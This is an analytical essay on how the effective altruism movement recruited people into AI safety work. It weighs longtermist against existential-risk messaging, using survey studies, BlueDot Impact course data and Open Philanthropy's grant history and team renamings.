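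People on both sides worried about honesty. Zabel shared some of Plant's unease about introducing people to one thing while expecting them to end up working on another. One reply was that it is also slightly dishonest to persuade people with reasons the recruiter doesn't find the most compelling. A commenter called Arepo argued that "you and everyone you love" might die in any disaster that kills most people, yet many recruiters who give this warning work only on disasters that could kill everybody. Someone who joined because of the warning might be surprised to find so little interest in nuclear war.

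The later forum essay *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* accepts part of Barnes's point, agreeing that work on making the far future better, as opposed to making sure there is one, probably does need longtermism. It still favors discussing particular projects over the general theory. A commenter replied that longtermists make up most of the people who think carefully about how strange a world with advanced AI could become, and that safety researchers who don't think about this often do less useful work. If so, recruiters who drop longtermism might find just as many people, but their work might be less useful.

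Another commenter expected longtermism to matter more over time. Some ways of reducing extinction risk are so cheap that they make sense on almost any moral view. Once governments have paid for those, perhaps within a few decades, longtermists will want things that other people don't.

### Tests of names and messages

Most of this debate took place without data. When Barnes's post appeared in November 2023, David Moss of Rethink Priorities wrote that he knew of no study directly comparing the approaches.

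In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill had cited earlier Rethink Priorities tests in which, he said, educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the three best messages said that the pandemic showed the need to prepare for threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that people's children or grandchildren would probably face a disaster, and the third was about leaving a good future to later generations. Two of the three are mostly about risk, and none requires thinking thousands of years ahead, so the results don't favour longtermism as clearly as MacAskill suggested.

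Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies on the question in November 2024, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated ideas connected with effective altruism. A third saw only the names, a third saw only short descriptions, and the rest saw both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. When asked to pick a favourite and a least favourite, people chose it least often as their favourite and most often as their least favourite.

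Another study asked about 1,200 British adults to rate ideas and causes on a seven-point scale, showing them each item's name and description together. The last column below shows an estimate of how often a person would rate AI safety above the other item.

| Item | Average rating | Chance that AI safety rates higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
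| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

The gap between AI safety and longtermism is large for a survey of this kind. But longtermism's average of 4.75 is above the midpoint of 4, so the typical respondent mildly liked it and liked everything else more. British respondents were also least interested in learning about longtermism and most interested in learning about catastrophic risks and AI safety.

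The wording may explain some of the gap. In the American study, the description of catastrophic risk reduction mentioned pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, while the description of longtermism was abstract and referred to a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Respondents also rated several items side by side, which encourages comparison. A student who hears about longtermism from a friend has no such list to compare it with.

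The remaining study tested wording directly. About 1,400 Americans each saw either a mild or a more provocative description of eight causes. For AI, the mild version talked about making the technology safe through research and regulation, and the provocative one mentioned human extinction. People generally liked the provocative versions less, though the difference varied widely between causes. They liked pandemic preparedness just as much when the description mentioned the destruction of humanity, perhaps because they had just lived through a pandemic.

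Rethink Priorities warned readers not to rely heavily on pilots with so few descriptions, but it also gave a good reason to run more. On a prediction market, the favourite answer was wrong for four of six questions about the results. Bettors expected the British public to prefer effective altruism and effective giving to the items about risk, but the public preferred the items about risk.

These studies measured reactions to a sentence or two, and a full argument can be more persuasive. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) gave people short texts and videos making the philosophical case for longtermism. Afterwards, people's beliefs, support for policies and donations all shifted in favour of future generations. Much of the effect seemed to come through greater belief in longtermism itself. So people who aren't drawn to the name can still change their minds when somebody explains the idea.

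The shorter pitch does not easily win over the public either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might get them involved in politics. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, according to the version on the Centre for Future Generations' website, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. This is consistent with the high rating for AI safety in Britain, because people can want safe AI and still dislike hearing that it might kill them.

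### What students did after reading the case

Recruiters mostly approach students, who may react differently from the general public. In Rethink Priorities' studies, younger people liked longtermism somewhat more than older people did, though it still did poorly among the young.

Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022) surveyed 938 New York University students before ChatGPT existed for *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*. Only 7.4% could explain what effective altruism was. After reading a one-page introduction, a quarter agreed with it fairly strongly (a score of 6 or 7 out of 7). The researchers classed 8.8% as extremely sympathetic, and only about one in seven of those had already known of the movement.

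The students then read a short case for reducing existential risk, including Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of catastrophe this century. This was close to the pitch Nanda had proposed a few months earlier. Afterwards, 51% put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10% or more, ten times the 1% that Nanda thought sufficient for AI. Yet nearly half of that 51% did not agree that reducing existential risk was among the most important global problems.

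So about a quarter of all the students believed the risk was much larger than the shorter pitch requires and still weren't persuaded to make it a priority. Some may only have been repeating the number they had just read. But the result counts against the assumption, shared by Nanda and Zabel, that the factual claims are most of what persuades people.

Caviola and colleagues also asked students what would make them excited to join the movement. On a seven-point scale, reducing extreme poverty scored 5.1, improving the very long-term future 4.9 and reducing the risk of extinction 4.5. So these students preferred the longtermist aim to reducing extinction risk, the aim in the shorter pitch. The researchers described the longtermist aim in plain words, without the term "longtermism", which may have raised its score. AI safety interested the students least of the careers they were asked about.

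Students' stated intentions were a poor guide to their actions. In the survey, 43% could imagine changing career to do the most good. When the researchers offered a newsletter about effective altruism, about 250 students said they were interested, but only about 22 of them clicked on the link at the end, and at most two signed up.

Even a perfect measure of how much people like a message could mislead a recruiter, and none of these experiments tracked what jobs participants went on to take. Suppose 70% of students like one message and one in 10,000 changes career because of it, while 40% like another and one in 1,000 changes career. The second message recruits ten times as many people. A field with a few thousand workers grows by finding unusual people, and longtermism could strongly influence a few people while boring or annoying most of an audience.

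### Courses and groups about AI alone

The best-known course that teaches only AI safety started because of problems in a Cambridge reading group. In 2020, newcomers couldn't follow the discussions and didn't return, while the regulars were tired of explaining the basics. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student there, wrote a curriculum. The local effective altruism group turned it into an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, with weekly readings and small discussions modelled on the movement's own fellowships. An early version opened with readings on how AGI might work, why computing power matters and when AGI might arrive.

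For the summer 2021 round, the organisers expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They accepted 168 people. The 83 who filled in a feedback form thought the course had made them 10% more likely, on average, to pursue a career in AI safety. They estimated both their old and new chances after the course ended, which makes it easy to exaggerate a change.

The team behind the course founded BlueDot Impact in 2022, when 400 people took its first AI safety course. BlueDot Impact says it trained 900 people in 2023, after adding AI governance and biosecurity, and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026, more than 10,000 people had taken its courses. It had raised $71 million and planned to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

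These numbers show that a programme can attract thousands of people without teaching longtermism first, but they don't show how those people became interested in AI. Jones (2024) gives a partial answer in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Of the people BlueDot accepted onto that course, 20% had heard of it through the effective altruism community, 15% through 80,000 Hours, 8% through search engines, and another 20% through recommendations that Jones couldn't assign to any group.

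At least a third of the participants had come through the older recruitment route more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Some of the unassigned recommendations probably came from effective altruists too. The course had therefore not yet replaced the organisations that used to teach longtermism, although participants who heard about it through 80,000 Hours were not necessarily longtermists.

Applicants from these older sources also did better. BlueDot accepted 58% of those who had heard of the course from 80,000 Hours and 63% of those from LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, compared with 14% of those from LinkedIn adverts. Among participants, 30% of the LessWrong group finished a high-quality project, as did 16% of the 80,000 Hours group and none of the LinkedIn group.

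Jones suspected that BlueDot was more likely to accept people who already shared its way of thinking about AI safety and had considered how they might contribute. If so, some of the persuading happened on the movement's websites before the course began. But the advert group was small, and early signs from the next round suggested that BlueDot was doing at least ten times better per dollar spent on LinkedIn, so it may simply have been bad at advertising before.

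Student groups for AI safety have a similar history. Mukobi founded Stanford's after joining the university's effective altruism club. The research programme MATS began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and MATS's current director, Kidd, came to AI through an effective altruism group and *The Precipice*. Members of such groups don't need to share that background. Kaufman, who credits Harvard's AI safety group, had worried about superintelligence long before he joined.

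This complicates any count of people who came to AI safety without longtermism. A student who takes a BlueDot course in 2026 may never hear the word. But if the founders of these programmes wouldn't have started them without longtermism, it indirectly helped bring the student in. It's unclear from the histories of Kidd and Mukobi whether the programmes would have been started anyway.

Funders have helped these groups operate separately from the movement. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $886,285 for Kairos, which provides advice, workshops and mentors for AI safety groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*. The programmes now also send people on to each other. ML4Good, which runs training camps for about 20 people at a time, told applicants for its 2026 camps that it was looking for people who had taken a BlueDot or university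 course or gone to a local group's events. The programmes are still connected to the movement, though. In May 2026, effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* was still advertising a BlueDot programme.

### ChatGPT and the change of message

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Zabel had drafted her memo but before she published it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the same month. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and the scandal damaged the movement's reputation. Recruiters began to say less about longtermism while AI was becoming widely known and effective altruism harder to promote.

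Suppose a student group had 100 applicants in 2021 for a course that included longtermism, then dropped longtermism and had 250 applicants in 2023. The increase wouldn't show that dropping longtermism helped. If publicity about AI would have tripled applications anyway, the group would have had 300 applicants had it kept longtermism, so the change reduced applications by 50. A fall in applications would have been just as hard to interpret, because the scandal might have caused it.

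BlueDot's growth can't be used to separate these causes, because its course was about AI both before and after ChatGPT. Enrolment more than doubled between the summer of 2021 and 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out, and nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. BlueDot was also adding subjects and raising money over those years.

Zabel's notes have the same problem. By 2023 she thought it was less true that few people had come in through the risk argument alone, and she considered visible AI progress the strongest reason to use that argument. This fits her theory that the shorter pitch works better as the danger becomes more obvious. In August 2023, *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* also noted that many people working on AI risk and pandemics were not much motivated by the long-term future. But a pitch that works once people have used chatbots might have failed in 2016,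 when a recruiter first had to convince people that such machines were possible.

The 2021 course is the best test of recruiting without longtermism from before ChatGPT. It attracted five times as many applicants as its organisers expected, though they thought pandemic lockdowns might partly explain this. They had also advertised on mailing lists for effective altruism groups, so the course doesn't meet Laing's later request for a test with a group that recruits from outside the movement.

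## What funders wrote when they paid for recruitment

Open Philanthropy supplied much of the money for courses, student groups and career advice. Zabel led the team there that paid for recruitment. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022), she reported that the team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By March 2022 it had committed more than $65 million for that year. According to Bergal, it gave away over $150 million in 2025.

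In *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected Open Phil to make well over $500 million in grants for AI and biosecurity that year. If that total includes the recruitment money, recruitment accounted for roughly 30% of it.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages hardly mention longtermism. Yet for several years, the budget behind many of the grants had the word in its name.

### The early grants

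Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell and run by Holden Karnofsky, at first gave almost nothing to groups that promoted effective altruism. Karnofsky (2015) explained why in *Why the Open Philanthropy Project isn't currently funding organizations*. He thought these grants would take too much of his senior staff's time and that other donors already knew the groups well. He also worried about favouring groups that promoted GiveWell, but he didn't mention future generations.

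Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $1,125,000 to 80,000 Hours, mainly because of its record of changing people's career plans. By late 2016, 80,000 Hours had counted about 1,500 plan changes, weighted by value, at an average cost of £472 each. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, was fairly confident that at least half were meaningful. If only half were, each meaningful change cost about £940. He also found some of 80,000 Hours' documents "salesy" and thought it gave too little credit to the rest of the effective altruism movement.

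This case includes no claim about future people, but longtermism could have affected it through the weights 80,000 Hours used. It typically gave one point for a giving pledge and ten for starting graduate school in AI safety. Deciding that one such student is worth ten donors requires a judgment about how much AI safety matters, which may depend on whether future generations count. Beckstead largely accepted the one-point ratings but would have set the ten-point ratings somewhat higher.

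Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports student groups, $2.5 million in March 2017. Its reasons, in *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)*, were again mostly about donations and people. The Centre had secured pledges worth $1.4 billion, from which Open Philanthropy expected at least $150 million in donations that charities would not otherwise have received. The Centre had also brought "valuable talent" into the movement, though Open Philanthropy did not say which problems it wanted these people to work on. Part of the money was for local groups. Open Philanthropy estimated a 75% chance that Ajeya Cotra, one of its analysts, would judge by early 2018 that the Centre's support for student groups had improved.

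Later grant pages give much less explanation. Open Philanthropy set its 2018 grant to 80,000 Hours using a formula it had announced the year before, and the result equaled the amount 80,000 Hours had raised from other donors. In 2019 a committee of staff and outside advisers began to set the size of some of the largest grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that each member divided a fixed budget among the groups, and the funder averaged the answers. If three members gave a group $2 million, $3 million and $5.5 million, it would receive $3.5 million. That average would not show whether a member was thinking of future generations or the next ten years.

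The table shows how Open Philanthropy described the purpose of some of these grants.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose or area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | $1,125,000 | Expanding and supporting the effective altruism community |
| 2017 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $2,500,000 | Growing and empowering the effective altruism community |
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours | $510,000 | Work related to effective altruism |
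| 2020 | 80,000 Hours | $3,457,284 | Growing the community focused on reducing global catastrophic risks |
| 2021 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $7,500,000 | Growing the community that researches humanity's long-run future |
| 2022 | 80,000 Hours | $1,250,000 | Growing the community focused on reducing global catastrophic risks |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | $2,700,000 | Marketing, under catastrophic-risks capacity building |

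When Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours in 2020 and the Centre in 2021, it wrote both times that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. The largest grant to the Centre was $26 million in general support from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* records the last grant in the table, which paid for the advertising that 80,000 Hours later cut back.

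Few of these statements of purpose refer to the long term. An exception is Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation, which was meant to encourage approaches to longtermism that gave more emphasis to goals shared by people with different values. This suggests Open Philanthropy was willing to mention longtermism when a grant was specifically about it. Its silence elsewhere is weaker evidence, because most of the later pages give hardly any reasons.

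### The longtermist budget

In February 2022 Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two teams, one handling effective altruism from a global health and wellbeing perspective and the other, Zabel's, from a longtermist perspective.

Zabel's team drew on the "longtermist budget", which she defined as money for projects "motivated by the longtermist view". The team aimed to increase the number of people able to work on longtermist priorities, such as reducing existential risk. A grant qualified if it was likely to do more good than the last dollar the longtermist budget would spend.

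For some newer programmes, Zabel's team compared grants by how much good longtermist work they would produce per hour of staff time. Suppose a $100,000 grant takes ten hours to arrange and produces two years of useful work, while a $300,000 grant takes five hours and produces three years. The first produces more work per dollar, but the second produces three times as much per hour of staff time. Zabel preferred to save time because people to help spend the money were scarcer than the money itself.

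That August, her colleague Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* asked for projects that "look good on a longtermist worldview". He described the team's aim as increasing the number of people trying to make the long-term future as good as possible.

These statements are much stronger evidence for the funding claim than anything on the grant pages. Longtermism determined which budget the money came from, what the team was trying to achieve and how it compared some of its options. None of this appears in the 2017 case for 80,000 Hours.

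The people receiving the money didn't have to be longtermists, though. Zabel noted that her team sometimes supported a project for different reasons than the people running it had. She listed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and university groups for AI safety among the projects that might deserve much more money. A student could therefore take a course that never mentioned future generations, even if its funder was mainly concerned with them.

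### From longtermism to catastrophic risks

In her essay on recruiting without longtermism, published on 2 June 2023, Zabel still said she led the "Longtermist EA Community Growth" team. By 29 September, Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles* (2023) was advertising jobs in "GCR Capacity Building". The team's name therefore probably changed that summer, though Zabel had drafted her essay a year earlier and might have left an old name in it. Open Philanthropy also told applicants that the wider division, its Global Catastrophic Risks team, had formerly been the Longtermism team.

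Barnes guessed that public relations explained almost all of the movement's shift away from the word. Zabel replied that "this isn't mostly a PR thing for me" and pointed out that she had shared a draft of her argument in the summer of 2022, before the FTX scandal. She wrote that many people doing outreach were already focused on catastrophic risks or AI and kept using less accurate terms out of habit. She favoured the new term more strongly as she came to expect powerful AI sooner.

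The early draft is good evidence that Zabel had a reason other than the scandal. But she was speaking for herself, and the draft doesn't explain why the team waited another year. By the time the name changed, FTX had collapsed, ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and reporters had begun to ask about Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy. Any of these might have persuaded her colleagues.

If Zabel's account is right, the team's reasons had changed before its name did, and some of the staff relied on longtermism less than the 2022 name suggested. The new name doesn't prove that everyone had stopped relying on longtermism.

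Giving What We Can made a similar change around the same time. Its researcher Michael Townsend said in the same discussion that it had renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". The new name was meant to include donors worried about the next few decades as well as those who wanted to protect future generations. Giving What We Can would still recommend projects that made sense only to a longtermist. Townsend said that arguments like Zabel's were a large part of the motivation, so the two changes weren't independent.

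Some older grants now carry the newer label. Open Philanthropy lists the Centre's 2017 grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a name it adopted six years later, although the text still describes work to grow the effective altruism community. It describes the 2022 grant to 80,000 Hours as work to grow the community focused on catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, refers instead to "the EA community" on its website, in *80,000 Hours — General Support*. Open Philanthropy probably updated its own wording later. Using today's labels to date the change in motives could easily give an answer that is wrong by several years.

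The team's work seems to have changed less than its name. Rose, Bergal and Bastian Stern were on the team before and after the change, and the team continued to fund 80,000 Hours and the Centre. Open Philanthropy described the renamed team's purpose as increasing the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity. The description still included the phrase "protecting the future of human civilization", which would appeal to longtermists and to many other people.

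More of the money went to groups explicitly focused on these risks. Open Philanthropy supported the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a network of students and professionals, and gave $62,000 for two courses on existential risk at MIT. These grants fit the new name well, but Zabel had already wanted to fund AI safety groups under the old name.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and split the recruitment work between two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient Giving said that the team's members, structure and work had not changed. Open Philanthropy had already renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". It explained that the new name better reflected the programme's full range, and that some people had wrongly thought the funder opposed AI development.

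### The case for funding AI work

The reasons for funding AI work look different from what the team wrote in 2022. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued that AI was unusually important, that other philanthropists neglected it and that useful work was possible. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. By "transformative" he meant changing the world at least as much as farming or industry had. He worried about misuse and accidents. One of his main aims was to get more people with technical training to think about these risks, so recruitment was part of the case for funding from the start.

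Karnofsky made no appeal to future generations, although he mentioned that misuse could have permanent effects. He wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, he would still make AI a focus area, but a lower priority. That position doesn't require longtermism, because many people alive in 2016 would still be alive 30 or 40 years later. But it is easier to defend if people born in the meantime also count.

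Two years earlier, in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) had written that most of the good his organisation did might come from its effects on future generations. He said this view made him more interested in catastrophic risks. Without it, he would probably have favoured helping the world's poor, and he would have been far more interested in animal welfare. He was speaking for himself, but thought most of the staff would accept most of what he wrote.

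This is the clearest statement from a funder about what it might have done without longtermism, and it supports the funding claim. But Karnofsky's longtermism was moderate. He gave only limited weight to Bostrom's argument that the possible size of the future population outweighs everything else. He also denied that reducing catastrophic risks was the obvious choice, no matter how highly one valued the far future. He argued that a donor might do more for later generations by helping people now, since past improvements in health and wealth had benefited everyone who came after.

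His 2014 statement may also have been out of date by 2016, because he had come to see a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That could have made AI a priority for him even leaving aside future generations, but he didn't say in the 2016 essay whether it did.

Karnofsky's personal views mattered a good deal. In another 2016 essay, about how his mind had changed, he explained that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few key people, including himself, major influence over its causes and grants. He did not drop longtermism after that. 80,000 Hours introduced a later interview with him by saying he thought it reasonable to go from caring about people on the other side of the world to caring about people not yet born, and then about digital people. The title of Karnofsky (2023), *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, suggests that he was still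 setting a separate standard for longtermist grants in January 2023.

### Dividing the money between causes

A funder can choose between two AI projects without deciding how much future people matter, but longtermism is more relevant to a choice between an AI project and malaria nets. If one course produces twice as many safety researchers per dollar as another, it is the better choice whether their work protects 8 billion people or many trillions.

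The same is true of Bergal's main argument for recruitment, which is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life adds almost a whole career to their own. That would nearly double the value of their AI safety work, whatever that value is. The argument gives a reason to move money from research to recruitment, but not from global health to AI.

Open Philanthropy makes that larger decision when it divides its money between global health and wellbeing and catastrophic risks. Its staff reconsidered the split at the end of 2022. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024), who had become sole chief executive, gives three main reasons for moving more towards catastrophic risks, none of them about future generations.

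The first was a fall in the funder's own assets. The funder had many global health options of similar quality, so raising its standard slightly would rule out a lot of them. The best catastrophic-risk projects were so far above the standard that they would still pass.

Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. The fund's collapse more than halved the money Berger's colleagues expected the field to receive. They assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total, so if a field's expected funding falls from $20 billion to $8 billion, each extra dollar does two and a half times as much good.

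The last factor was AI itself. Governments had become more willing to act, and Berger personally had come to expect a larger transformation.

These reasons are good, and someone with no interest in the distant future could accept them. But they explain why the funder moved money from one side to the other, not how it originally divided the money. Even if longtermism had justified the original split, the funder would not have needed to mention it when explaining the later changes.

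The funder's standard for global health, which Berger put at about $50 per extra year of healthy life, gives a rough test of this. Lewis estimated that reducing extinction risk costs $9,200 per year of life, counting only people alive today, which is more than 180 times the standard. The optimistic forum estimate of $375 per life is well under it, at about $12 per year if each person has 32.5 years left, as Lewis assumed. Both estimates are for broad spending on existential risk, and a well-chosen grant might do much better. Still, a funder that ignored future generations would have to be confident that the cost was close to the optimistic figure before it moved money from malaria to AI.

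Some people whose job is to choose between projects are that confident. In the discussion of Barnes's post, Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project wrote that the project's rough estimates favoured preventing catastrophes even over a ten-year horizon. He hadn't compared this with animal welfare work, and the result depended on accepting very uncertain estimates.

Longtermism can still affect budgets because, as the grantmaker Max Nadeau has pointed out, it influences how the funder weighs existential risks against lesser catastrophes. Grants for both can appear under "global catastrophic risks", so readers can't tell from the label which the funder prioritized.

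Berger explained that Open Philanthropy recommends grants, but its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, decide what to do with their money. Although they usually follow the advice, their reasons for paying for a grant may differ from a staff member's reasons for recommending it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one funder's papers, and other funders' documents add little. Berger described the FTX Future Fund as mainly focused on catastrophic risks, but he wrote this after the fund had collapsed and after Open Philanthropy had changed its own vocabulary. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of 80,000 Hours* records $120,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in January 2020 but gives no reason for it.

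### Recruits who became grantmakers

Many of the people who wrote these documents had come through the recruitment route themselves. In her 2023 essay, Zabel counted herself among the many people who had come to focus on existential risk through effective altruism. She added that some of them had been "longtermists-second", meaning that they wanted to improve the far future whether or not they thought they lived at an especially important time. She was describing a wider group than her own team and didn't say how many of her colleagues had followed each step.

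The funder's staff and the recruiters had known each other for a long time, so they didn't need to explain longtermism to one another in a grant write-up. In 2014, before Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky published a recorded conversation about how helping people now affects the future. The other participants included Beckstead, who later investigated the 2017 grant, and Wiblin, who later wrote 80,000 Hours' AI profile.

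A funder that hires from a community and then asks that community whether its priorities are right will hear a lot of agreement. Karnofsky saw some of this danger. In 2015 he described the effective altruism community as a source of potential staff, and said many of the people already working for him had strong social ties to it. The next year he listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about prioritising AI.

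Bergal's article gives later examples. Catherine Brewer, who had come through 80,000 Hours and the Oxford group, applied to Open Philanthropy as she was graduating. Nadeau met Cotra during an internship, and by the time he finished his degree she had offered him a job at Open Philanthropy. Julian Hazell received a career grant from the funder and later made grants for it. Townsend told Barnes that he found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it. He later joined the renamed capacity-building team.

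None of this shows that longtermism brought all four into grantmaking. Nadeau, for one, was worried about AI before he met anyone in the field. Townsend's case is the most useful because he strongly believed in longtermism when he joined a team without the word in its name. His colleagues may well have had other reasons for doing the same work.

Longtermism could affect which grants are made by influencing who becomes a grantmaker, even if the written reasons for every grant are entirely about the next decade. As an invented example, suppose ten grantmakers control equal budgets, and six took the job because of longtermism. If the people hired in their place would have made 70% of the same grants, then 18% of all the grants would not have been made without longtermism. Nobody has published the real numbers.

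From 2019 to 2021, Zabel's team committed about $103 million to recruitment, which she says came from the longtermist budget. Most respondents to the funder's 2023 survey named a programme that the team was funding. Some of them may have joined for companionship or out of fear of AI, without ever accepting longtermism, but longtermist money still helped pay for the group or course that recruited them.
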